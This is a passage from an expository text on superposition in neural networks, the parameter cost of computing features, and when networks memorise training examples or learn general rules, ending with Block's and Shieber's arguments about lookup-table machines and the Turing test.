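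If each of n features is equally likely to start out strongest on any of m neurons, the expected number of pairs on the same neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 16 neurons for every feature, but about eight pairs still start out on the same neuron. In about half of these pairs, the two features have weights of opposite sign, as in the example with two features in one dimension. If two such features are never active together, ReLU removes all the interference, so separating them would not reduce the training loss. If they are sometimes active together, the network makes errors that it had enough neurons to avoid.

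A neuron can also respond to several features whose directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that in language models, the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form. A neuron that responds to bats in caves and bats in cricket might just be responding to the word "bat".

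The inputs that most strongly activate a neuron can mislead even when they form a coherent pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found such patterns about as often for random directions in the activations as for the neurons themselves. Showing that a layer is in superposition because it has too few dimensions would require finding more features than dimensions and recovering each feature from the activations.

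## How many parameters it takes to compute with overlapping features

Before a layer can hold a feature, the network has to compute it. To predict "chips" after "fish and", for example, it might combine two features, "the previous token is 'fish'" and "the current token is 'and'", into their logical AND, a new feature that is active only when both are. With superposition, a layer can hold a very large number of such features using few parameters, but computing them can take far more, so the size of the model limits how many it can compute.

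### Holding and computing

Representing n on-or-off features takes on the order of log n dimensions if few are active at once, so squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions needed.

A single ReLU neuron can compute an AND. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. A layer with a separate neuron for the AND of each pair of features would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. A network that computes in superposition instead uses each neuron for many ANDs.

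### Counting the possible tasks

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far this sharing can go. They consider a network design that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, with the parameters determining which list it computes. Suppose that there are 1,000 input features and that the list contains 100,000 different pairs in a given order. The first entry can be any of the 499,500 pairs, the next can be any of the remaining 499,499, and so on. The number of possible lists is therefore

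499,500 × 499,499 × ... × 399,501, or about 2^1,877,000.

Any two of these lists require different outputs for some input, so they need different parameter settings. B bits allow at most 2ᴮ settings, so the parameters must take up at least 1.88 million bits, or nearly 19 per AND. In general, q ANDs need on the order of q log q bits.

The paper's abstract states this as a minimum number of parameters, but the proof counts bits. As with Kajitsuka and Sato's transformer, a network could use fewer parameters if each were more precise. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the minimum number of parameters also grows as q log q. Computing the 100,000 ANDs takes at least 117,000 parameters of 16 bits each.

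The limit on neurons also depends on the network having a fixed number of layers, each with a square grid of weights. A grid connecting w neurons to w others has w² weights, so w must be at least on the order of √(q log q). If the 117,000 parameters form a single grid, w must be at least 343. Conversely, w neurons can compute at most on the order of w²/log w features, although they could hold exponentially many.

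So superposition might reduce the number of neurons from 100,000 to a few hundred, but it can hardly reduce the storage. Simply listing the two members of each pair takes 10 bits per member, or 2 million bits in all, and the minimum of 1.88 million is only 6% lower. A layer with a neuron for every AND wastes space if it stores its whole grid of 100 million weights, since nearly all of them are zero. Superposition can avoid storing those zeros, but it can't compress the list of pairs. The minimum holds for almost all lists, though not for one that follows a simple rule, such as pairing each feature with the next.

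The limit holds even if the network is allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit choose a set of lists so different that any two disagree on more than twice the permitted share of inputs. A network that makes the permitted errors on one list is still closer to that list than to any other in the set, so its behaviour identifies the list. Error-correcting codes use the same idea to recover a message when some digits are wrong. The set is large enough that the minimum is still on the order of q log q bits. Shi and colleagues point out that this proof counts errors only on inputs that activate one of the listed pairs. If the list covers few of the possible pairs, a network that always outputs zero is right on most other inputs.

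The order of the list matters more. If the network only has to compute the right set of 100,000 ANDs, in any order, the minimum in this example falls to about 361,000 bits, or 3.6 bits per AND. If the set contains all 499,500 pairs, counting gives no minimum, because there is only one such set. But in a language model it matters which output is which, because "fish and" should lead to "chips" and "vice" to "versa".

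### A network that comes close to the minimum

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any list of ANDs with on the order of √q log q neurons and q log² q parameters, which average a constant number of bits each. It uses only about √(log q) times the minimum number of neurons and about log q times the minimum number of bits.

In the simplest case, where each input belongs to just one AND, the network works as follows:

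1. It gives each AND a small random set of neurons, called its channel.
2. Each active input adds 1 to every neuron in its AND's channel, and a bias subtracts 1 from every neuron. After ReLU, the channel's neurons are at about 1 if both inputs are active and about 0 otherwise.
3. The network averages over each channel to get the result. Channels overlap, so a neuron can receive a stray signal from another AND, but this affects only a few of the neurons in the average.
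4. It encodes the results in superposition again and uses thresholds to remove the remaining noise, so the next layer receives exact values.

When an input belongs to many ANDs, separate channels for those ANDs would interfere too much, so the network gives the input its own channel, which all its ANDs use.

The guarantee covers at most two active inputs. For k active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ log n. With 20 active inputs, k2ᵏ alone is over 20 million. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that on-or-off features do not capture the continuous values in modern models. But they report that later experiments found the same kind of channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

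### Computing every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study how to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. They connect each neuron to a random selection of the inputs with a weight of 1 and give it a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two of its inputs are active. A later layer computes whether both inputs in a particular pair are active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

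Suppose that there are 10,000 neurons, that each input connects to a random 5% of them, and that three inputs are active. Any two inputs have about 25 neurons in common, and the average readings are:

| Pair | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Both members active | 1.05 |
| One member active | 0.10 |
| Neither active | 0.007 |

If only one member of the pair is active, each of the 25 neurons the pair shares stays at zero unless it is also connected to another active input. Each of the other two active inputs connects to only 5% of these neurons, so a threshold of one half gives the right answer for most pairs. The method depends on features being sparse, because with 11 active inputs the reading for a pair with one active member would average 0.5.

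Inactive inputs contribute nothing, so the average readings are the same for 1,000 inputs as for a million. More inputs require more neurons only because a few of the many pairs will have unusually noisy readings by chance. The number of neurons the proof requires grows only as the eighth power of log n. But Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features, so we can infer little from the formula about networks of practical size.

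That result assumes that each input arrives separately. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, reading them adds interference, and the proof for a single layer needs about √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over many layers, the errors would build up, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct the readings before the next computation. This raises the requirement to about n^(2/3) neurons. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for many layers is only a proof sketch.

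This doesn't contradict the limit that Adler and Shavit proved, because their limit applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs, and computing all pairs is a single fixed task. If the limit did apply, √(q log q) would be more than n/2 for the roughly n²/2 pairs, far above √n. The weights don't have to record which pairs to compute, so they can be random.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with ordinary random weights makes every AND readable before any training. So being able to read "fish and" from a layer's activations doesn't show that training created this feature or that the model uses it.

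### What this means for word patterns

A three-token pattern is the AND of three features, one for the token in each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 150,000 such features, three of which are active at a time, and 1.25 × 10¹⁴ patterns. If a model computed each pattern as a separate feature, in an arbitrary order, it would need about 5.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, according to the counting proof. That is 3.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters of 16 bits, or 350 times as many as in a trillion-parameter model. Even the 244 TB table described earlier, which stores only one next token for each pattern, would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Superposition can't lower the proof's requirement, because the proof holds however the network works.

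However, telling all these patterns apart takes far fewer parameters. The method of Hänni and colleagues also works for three inputs at a time if the bias is −2. Suppose a layer has 50,000 neurons and each of the 150,000 features connects to a random 10% of them. Each pattern then has about 50 neurons connected to all three of its tokens. The average output of these neurons is 1 when the pattern is present and about 0.1 when one of the three tokens is different. This layer has 7.5 billion weights, each 0 or 1. The weights are random and contain no information about English, so the layer works much like a hash function.

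A model runs short of parameters when it has to do something different with each pattern. Specifying an arbitrary three-token pattern takes about 47 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model has 128 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, so it could compute separate features for at most 2.7 billion arbitrarily chosen patterns, about one in 46,000 of all possible patterns. At the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the limit is about 600 million.

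This is a sounder version of the counting argument. It limits the number of patterns a model can treat independently, whether or not their directions overlap. The limit doesn't apply to patterns that follow a rule. If "haddock and" leads to "chips" for the same reason as "fish and", one feature for fried fish can handle both, and the model doesn't need 47 bits for each.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

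These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a small network in which training seemed to have found such weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 input features, most of them zero at any time, to output the ReLU of each feature. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

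Bhagat and colleagues, who shared a senior author with that study, traced the advantage to the network's design. The network encoded the inputs in random, slightly overlapping directions and had a connection that carried them straight to the output. Together, these mixed a little of the other features into each target, and the network apparently reduced its error by fitting this mixture. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

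In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the network without the direct connection. When training minimized the squared error, the network still learned half of the features and ignored the others. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about a twenty-sixth of the loss of the best comparison network without superposition. Raising errors to the fourth power favours spreading them out, because an error of 1 then adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of ½, compared with only four when errors are squared.

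In the trained network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest. Replacing the learned assignment of neurons with a random one that had little overlap raised the loss by only about 12%. So it hardly mattered which features shared a neuron, as we would expect if the sharing were arbitrary.

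This is good evidence of computation in superposition, but the network had 10,000 weights for 100 features, so it was not short of parameters, only of neurons. The result also depends on the loss, and language models minimize the average of −log p rather than either of these two losses.

Other learned solutions may be denser than the designs above, which connect each input to only a small share of the neurons. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied a small network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs and described its circuits as dense.

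Well-arranged directions are not evidence of learning either. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured the average squared interference that remains when the best linear decoder reads each feature. For random directions, it was within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, so a trained network that comes equally close has done no better than random directions on this measure.

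Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* that "a dimension count alone does not identify computation in superposition". They calculated how many dimensions a layer needs if it stores features in random directions and a separate threshold unit reads each pairwise AND. For about a trillion features, 1,024 of them active, their formula gives roughly 355,000 dimensions. But a different way of encoding the features needs only 2,048 dimensions, two for each active feature.

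That code represents the active features by a polynomial. If features 3 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

(y − 3)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 16y³ + 94y² − 240y + 225,

and the layer stores the four numbers −16, 94, −240 and 225. The polynomial is zero at 3 and 5, and at least 1 at every other whole number. To test whether two features are both active, a unit adds the polynomial's values at their two numbers and checks whether the total is below ½. Four dimensions are enough for any number of features, as long as only two are active. Nothing here resembles overlapping directions, yet someone who only compared the number of features with the number of dimensions might take it for superposition. The cost is in precision: with a million features, the last of the four numbers can reach 10²⁴, which takes about 80 bits to store.

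## When models store examples and when they learn shared features

A network can use superposition to store individual training examples as well as the features they share. Several groups have trained small networks on growing amounts of data to find out when the networks switch from storing examples to learning shared features. According to the counting argument, they should switch when they no longer have the capacity to store every example. Some of the experiments fit that account, but in others networks learned a general rule while they still had ample capacity to memorise every example.

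### Training examples as features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) asked how a language model could store passages that it can recite word for word. Detecting each passage with a separate neuron would take a great many neurons. Passages are good candidates for superposition because the model only has to continue one at a time, so they cannot interfere with each other.

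Henighan and colleagues tested this idea on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which turns a list of feature values into a few activations and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Elhage and colleagues had drawn new random inputs throughout training, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorise. Henighan and colleagues instead used a fixed training set of T examples and updated the weights 50,000 times, using the whole set each time. There were 10,000 features, about ten of them active in each example, and the squares of each example's values added up to 1. The network had only two activations, so its representations could be plotted in two dimensions.

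With small training sets, the network represented each training example as a feature. The activations for T examples were evenly spaced around a circle, forming a regular polygon with T corners. Five examples formed a regular pentagon, for instance. The directions of the 10,000 features were scattered irregularly.

If no two examples have an active feature in common, this arrangement can reproduce all of them perfectly. Suppose that the corners are at a distance r from the centre, and that the weights send each example to its own corner. To reconstruct an example, the network takes the dot product of its corner with every corner, and outputs each stored example at the resulting strength. The strength is r² for the right example and r² cos(360°/T) for its nearest neighbours. The biases lower all these strengths by some amount c, and ReLU removes any that are now negative. Only the right example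 remains, at its correct strength of 1, if

r² − c = 1 and r² cos(360°/T) − c ≤ 0,

which together require r² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)).

For five examples, r must be at least 1.2, and for 1,000 it must be at least 225. More examples therefore require larger and more precise weights, but not more dimensions. Two activations would be enough for any number of such examples if precision were unlimited.

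The network has only memorised its five training examples. They contain only about 50 of the 10,000 features, so a new example usually has none of those 50, and the network cannot reconstruct it. The network is not short of parameters, since it has 30,000. Because a network can store memorised examples in superposition, superposition is not evidence that it has learned anything general.

With more than about 5,000 examples, the network learned features instead of storing examples. Five features had long directions that formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. These directions also work for new examples, so the network generalises, but only slightly, because five of 10,000 equally important features account for about 0.05% of what it has to reconstruct.

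Between these two ranges, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the loss on new examples (the test loss) rose to a peak before it fell. Henighan and colleagues trained four networks with different random examples at each size, and the peak remained in their average test loss. Researchers call this double descent, because the error can fall, rise and then fall again as the amount of data or the size of the model increases. In networks with more than two dimensions, larger networks also did worse than smaller ones in some ranges.

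### Replications and a correction

Two outside researchers replicated the work, and Henighan and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three ranges, but in different places:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| The polygons start to break up | About 700 examples | About 100 |
| The network learns features | About 5,000 examples | About 20,000 |
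| Highest test loss | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. The peak loss in the original experiment was barely above that, while Jermyn's networks did far worse. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often, and again found double descent. He also found it with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

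Six months later, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to the untidy middle range in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a set of notes on preliminary results. They found that it arose partly because training had failed to find the best weights. When they tried many learning rates, which set how far each adjustment moves the weights, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and learning features gave a lower loss beyond that.

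What the network memorised also changed as the training set grew. Any two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing an active feature, but in a set of 1,000, each example shares one with about ten others. From about that size, the network could no longer store the examples exactly. Instead, it grouped examples with common features and stored the groups.

This is close to what the counting argument predicts, since a network that could not keep its examples separate stored something they had in common. Anthropic attributes this to overlap between examples, but limited storage may also have contributed. Recording which features are active takes over 100 bits per example, so 1,000 examples take over 100,000 bits. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter applied to this network, its 30,000 parameters would hold about 108,000 bits.

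### What determines the point of change

Jermyn tested two explanations for when the networks start to learn features. The first is that storing examples eventually fails because the polygon needs ever larger weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. If the explanation is right, stronger weight decay should make the networks switch to learning features at a smaller number of examples. Jermyn varied the strength of the weight decay, and the networks still switched at the same number.

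The second explanation is that a network needs several examples of a feature, in different combinations, before it can distinguish it from the features that occur with it. Jermyn varied how often the features were active and found that networks learned them once each had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. When each feature is active in one example in 1,000, that takes about 10,000 examples.

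If the second explanation is right, the networks changed because they had enough data to identify the features, rather than because they had run out of room. The later work at Anthropic supports this in one respect. At 10,000 examples, the same network still had room to reach a lower training loss by memorising, but ordinary training didn't find the weights that did so. The figure of ten appearances therefore depends on how the network is trained, since the best weights for the training set switched to features only after each had appeared about 500 times. Jermyn himself doubted that the second explanation was complete, because the pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

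He also tried repeating a single example. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, it replaced one of the five features in the pentagon, so the network stored four general features and one memorised example in the same two dimensions. Something similar could happen with repeated passages in web text.

### Whether the geometry reveals memorisation

In the toy network, a simple measure distinguishes memorisation from generalisation. The dimensionality of a feature is the share of a dimension that its direction has to itself:

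Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes wᵢ itself. It is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 2/5 for each direction in a perfect pentagon. Henighan and colleagues applied the same formula to the activations for training examples. In small training sets, the examples had a dimensionality of 2/T, as they should in a regular polygon, and the features had very low values. In large ones, five features stood out instead.

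In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in other networks. They trained four-layer networks, 2,000 units wide, on artificial mathematical functions, using either the correct answers or the same answers shuffled. When the answers are shuffled, a network can learn only the individual examples. With 20,000 examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 for the correct answers and 6.4 for the shuffled ones.

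In the final layer, the network trained on shuffled answers had a few features with clearly higher dimensionality than the rest, the pattern expected after successful learning. The network trained on correct answers, which generalised, had values that were spread out instead, though its first layer did show the expected pattern. The dimensionality of the training examples did not distinguish the two networks. Göring and colleagues note that there is no standard way to extend these measures beyond the toy model, but their result means that a tidy arrangement of directions inside a larger network is poor evidence about whether it has memorised or generalised.

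### Text that exceeds a model's capacity

In the experiment that most directly supports the counting argument, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on sets of 64-token sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They removed all duplicate sequences, because even the 1–2% that remained after the usual cleaning affected the measurements.

The test loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. The turning point came at about 100,000 sequences, depending on the model's size. This is roughly where one would expect it, because at 4 bits per token, 100,000 sequences carry about 26 million bits, which is the capacity of a model with about 7 million parameters. Memorisation, measured against a larger model trained on much more text, also rose and then declined.

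Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory", that a model that can no longer memorise examples individually is "forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity", and that this leads to generalisation. This is the counting argument stated in bits.

The timing of the turning point is evidence that running out of capacity pushes models to learn general structure. It depended on the model's size, whereas it would have come at the same number of sequences for every model if only the amount of data mattered. However, Morris and colleagues also found double descent at capacity in models trained on random strings, which have no general structure to learn. The best a model can do on new random strings is to give every token the same probability, so its test loss can fall only because it becomes less confident in wrong predictions. At least part of the fall on real text could have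 the same cause. The peak at capacity therefore shows that memorisation had been damaging the predictions, but not that running out of capacity produced the general structure the models learned.

Training also repeated each of the 100,000 sequences many times, about 20,000 if these models trained for as long as those in the random-string experiment. Large language models train on most of their text far fewer times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it.

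Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and counted how many sequences the models completed exactly. Models trained on very small sets completed all of them. The proportion fell as the training sets grew, but it levelled off above zero, close to the proportion for sequences the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that models trained on the largest sets completed sequences because the text was predictable, not because they had memorised it.

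### Why training might replace stored answers with a rule

Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity is full. The word originally described a change during training on a fixed set of examples. In 2021, Power and colleagues reported that a network could memorise its training set, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then start to get them right with further training. Neither the network's size nor its training set had changed, and it had already memorised every example, so a shortage of room cannot explain why it generalised.

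An influential explanation came from Google DeepMind. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied networks that learn addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. A network can store an answer for each training problem or learn a rule that works for all of them. With weight decay, training minimizes

prediction loss + α × ½|θ|²,

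where |θ|² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Larger weights let the network give the right answers with more confidence, which lowers the first term but raises the second. Stored answers need larger weights as the number of training problems grows, while a rule works with the same weights however many there are. Above some critical number of problems, the rule is therefore more efficient, giving the same confidence with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues argue that the network stores answers first because they are quicker to learn, then gradually shifts to the rule because it is more efficient.

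They checked the main assumption by training some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. These networks did need larger weights for larger training sets, while the weights of networks that used the rule did not depend on the number of problems.

The theory also predicted that the change could reverse. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule from all 12,769 problems and continued to train them on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, their accuracy on the other problems fell almost to zero. As predicted, this size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because weight decay penalizes both the stored answers and the rule. Near the critical size, the theory allows a lasting mixture of the two. At least 6 of 200 training runs ended in such a mixture, including one that levelled off at 83% accuracy on new problems.

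This explanation involves economy in the size of the weights, not their number, so the pressure would exist even if the network had far more parameters than it needed. Varma and colleagues predict that the threshold stays the same when weight decay gets stronger, so the result of Jermyn's first test doesn't rule out that weight decay favours general features.

Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that ordinary training has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also expect language to be more complicated than modular addition, with many partial solutions between storing an answer and learning a complete rule.

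### Larger and smaller networks on the same task

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on the same addition task and found that larger ones mostly learned the general rule from fewer examples. A network with a width of 64 needed about 3,000 training problems to become nearly perfect on new ones, while a network half as wide needed about 4,000. Both memorised their training problems first. This counts against the idea that a shortage of room leads networks to general rules, because the larger network had more room to memorise.

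Networks with a width of 8 were too small to memorise 3,000 problems. In some runs, such a network memorised part of the training set, then began to get new problems right as its accuracy on the training problems improved. Its weights grew during this change, whereas they shrink when a network groks, so the preference for small weights does not explain it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the network learned part of the rule because it had no other way to reduce its training loss. This is the clearest case of a shortage of parameters leading to generalisation, but the generalisation was partial and did not happen in every run.

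In another experiment, a network had to learn addition and memorise a set of arbitrary answers at the same time. It failed on new addition problems until it was about 1,570 times as large as a network that could learn addition when that was its only task. The memorisation task used up capacity, which should have made the network more likely to learn the rule for addition according to the counting argument, but it hindered that learning instead.

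Language models also have to learn rules, such as those of grammar and arithmetic, and memorize facts, such as telephone numbers and the names of obscure novelists. Huang and colleagues found that the network learned the rule at smaller sizes when they gave the two tasks separate parameters. A similar separation may explain the gains from DeepSeek's Engram, which puts much of a model's factual knowledge in a separate table.

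### A race between memorising and generalising

Grokking networks memorise first and generalise later. Song and Ye studied when this delay appears in two-layer transformers of many sizes, using division modulo a prime number p. With p = 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained the transformers on half of the possible problems and tested them on the other half.

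A natural guess is that the delay appears as soon as a network is large enough to memorise its training problems. But somewhat larger networks still generalised at once. One case with p = 107 is easy to work out:

- The training set has 5,671 problems. Storing an arbitrary answer to each takes log₂ 109 ≈ 6.8 bits, because the vocabulary consists of 107 numbers and two symbols. That makes about 38,400 bits.
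- A network with 137,000 parameters can store about 108,000 bits, according to the capacity that Song and Ye measured for their transformers. That is 2.8 times as much as it needs.
- In at least one of ten runs, this network reached 98% accuracy on new problems no later than it reached 99% on the training problems.

To explain this, Song and Ye measured two training times for each size of network, both counted in passes through the training data. The memorisation time is how long the network takes to learn random answers that contain as much information as the training set. The generalisation time is how long it takes to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems.

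Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill, and grew roughly as e^(15.5f). For the network above, f is about 0.36, and the fitted formulas give about 750 passes to memorise and about 190 to generalise. Larger networks do both faster, but memorisation time falls more steeply. When a network is large enough to memorise sooner than it can generalise, the delay appears.

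Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which the delay first appeared in all ten runs (rank correlation 0.99), though the first size was typically about 48% too large. The fitted formulas also predicted that above p ≈ 168, no network size would show the delay consistently. This was approximately right, as Song and Ye found five exceptions between p = 173 and p = 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199.

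For p = 197, the networks had up to 10 million parameters. If the capacity measured on much smaller networks still applies, the largest had over 50 times the capacity needed to memorise its training problems. At every size, the networks learned to solve new problems, on average, within 1.4 passes of learning the training problems.

Song and Ye may have overestimated how long their networks took to memorise the training problems. They measured accuracy on those problems with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but measured accuracy on new problems without it. In the tests with random answers, memorisation appeared 2 to 14 times faster when dropout was off for the measurement. Some networks that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have gone through a short period of memorisation. For the network with 137,000 parameters, a correction of this size could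 even reverse the order in which memorisation and generalisation appeared.

Even so, the networks had room to memorise everything and learned the rule with little or no delay, so they didn't need a shortage of capacity to learn it. Capacity still mattered, because memorising takes much longer when the data would fill more of the network. Limited capacity can therefore favour a rule by slowing memorising down, well before it makes memorising impossible. This is a weaker claim than the counting argument's, and it depends on how long the rule takes to learn. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly too little capacity to memorise it, so a shortage may have caused them to learn the rule.

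*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a text diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden characters instead of predicting the next token. Trained on text from Wikipedia, the model at first improved on both training text and new text. Later, its loss on new text suddenly rose and it began to copy training passages, exactly or almost exactly. The time before this happened grew in proportion to the size of the training set. The later copying shows that the model had the capacity to store those passages all along, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it generalised first.

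*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) suggests that in most practical cases, image diffusion models would take longer to start memorising than anyone could reasonably spend training them. If the same were true of language models, they could generalise because training ends before they start memorising, whatever their capacity.

All the networks in these experiments are small. The toy network has 30,000 parameters, and the largest transformers trained on modular arithmetic or FineWeb have tens of millions, hundreds of times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Most of them also had only a single rule or a set of independent features to learn, whereas language has many regularities that differ in how often they occur and how hard they are to learn. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has neither the room to store most of its text nor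 enough passes through it to memorise it, so researchers cannot tell from its ordinary training whether the lack of room or the lack of repetition made it learn shared features. To separate these causes, someone would have to train a large model on a text small enough for it to store, and check whether it still learned general structure before it memorised the text.

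## Success on text that could not have been stored

The counting argument compares a model's size with the number of word patterns but leaves out how well the model predicts. A tiny model could predict "the" every time and fail on most patterns, so a small size is evidence of general structure only if the model also does well on text it cannot have stored.

The Occam bound also required a measure of success, but it covered only average performance on text from the same source. One can instead test a system directly on new text. Philosophers debated what such a test proves long before large language models existed, asking whether a machine that converses well could be just a lookup table.

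### A table of every conversation

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass without any intelligence.

Block imagines a machine whose programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. They keep only the conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It responds sensibly to anything the judge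 types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the machine.

An obvious objection is that the list would be too long. Block used George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The machine could save space by storing a single reply to each remark, in a tree that branches only where the judge has a choice. But with 10¹⁵ choices for each of the judge's 50 remarks, the tree would still have 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

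Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He added that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole list could fit in a space the size of a human head.

### Why no such table could exist

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted that a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its answers in a table is logically possible. But he argued that passing even a short test is overwhelming evidence that a machine doesn't work this way, because the table would not fit in the universe.

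A judge can try only a tiny share of the possible conversations, so the machine might have been lucky. If it responds sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three quarters of k conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of the possible conversations, including those that nobody will ever try. If it works by looking up replies, its table has to cover every conversation it can handle.

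To find out how long the conversations must be, Shieber calculated a generous upper limit on the amount of information in the universe:

1. Quantum theory suggests that nothing smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across can store information. One bit in each cube of that size makes 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
2. The part of the universe that can affect us is at most about 15 billion light years across, taking the time since the big bang as its diameter. Its volume is less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
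3. This gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he raised to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe.

He took the entropy of English to be about five bits per word, so there are about 2⁵ⁿ plausible texts of n words. That number exceeds 10²⁰⁰ at about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at 200 words per minute. Strictly, only the judge's words count, because the table needs just one reply to each remark, so if the machine does half the talking, the test must last about a minute and a half to reach that number.

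The exact physical limit on storage hardly matters, because the length of the test grows only with the logarithm of the storage. A newer limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, reduces the length to 80 words. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 800 words would be enough. The result depends more on the entropy of English, which may be lower in long texts. But even at half a bit per word, the judge would need only about 1,300 words, or less than seven minutes.

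The same calculation gives a much shorter length for a language model. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2⁴⁴. At five bits per word, there are about 2⁴⁵ plausible nine-word prompts, which is more than the model has bits. If the model responds sensibly to most prompts of 20 or 30 words, chosen at random from all the plausible ones, it can't have stored a separate answer for each.

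Many people ask language models for the same things, so a table of answers to common questions could satisfy many of them. Shieber instead assumes that the judge chooses evenly from the whole range of questions. He also points out that the result should convince only the judge, because an onlooker cannot rule out that the machine was prepared for those questions. Published tests of language models have the same problem, since their questions may be in the training text.

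### Compact programs that are not tables

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and he allows that another argument might show that passing the test is not enough. A machine too small to contain a table of conversations must work out its replies from something more compact, but this could be many things.

Block had already described compact machines that he thought might not be intelligent. One calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It might do this for a decade without growing, because it would keep solving the same equations. Block thought that when you do philosophy, such a machine would only be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy itself. He had similar doubts about a computer that simulates a person's psychology, but according to Shieber, he later said that those doubts went too far.

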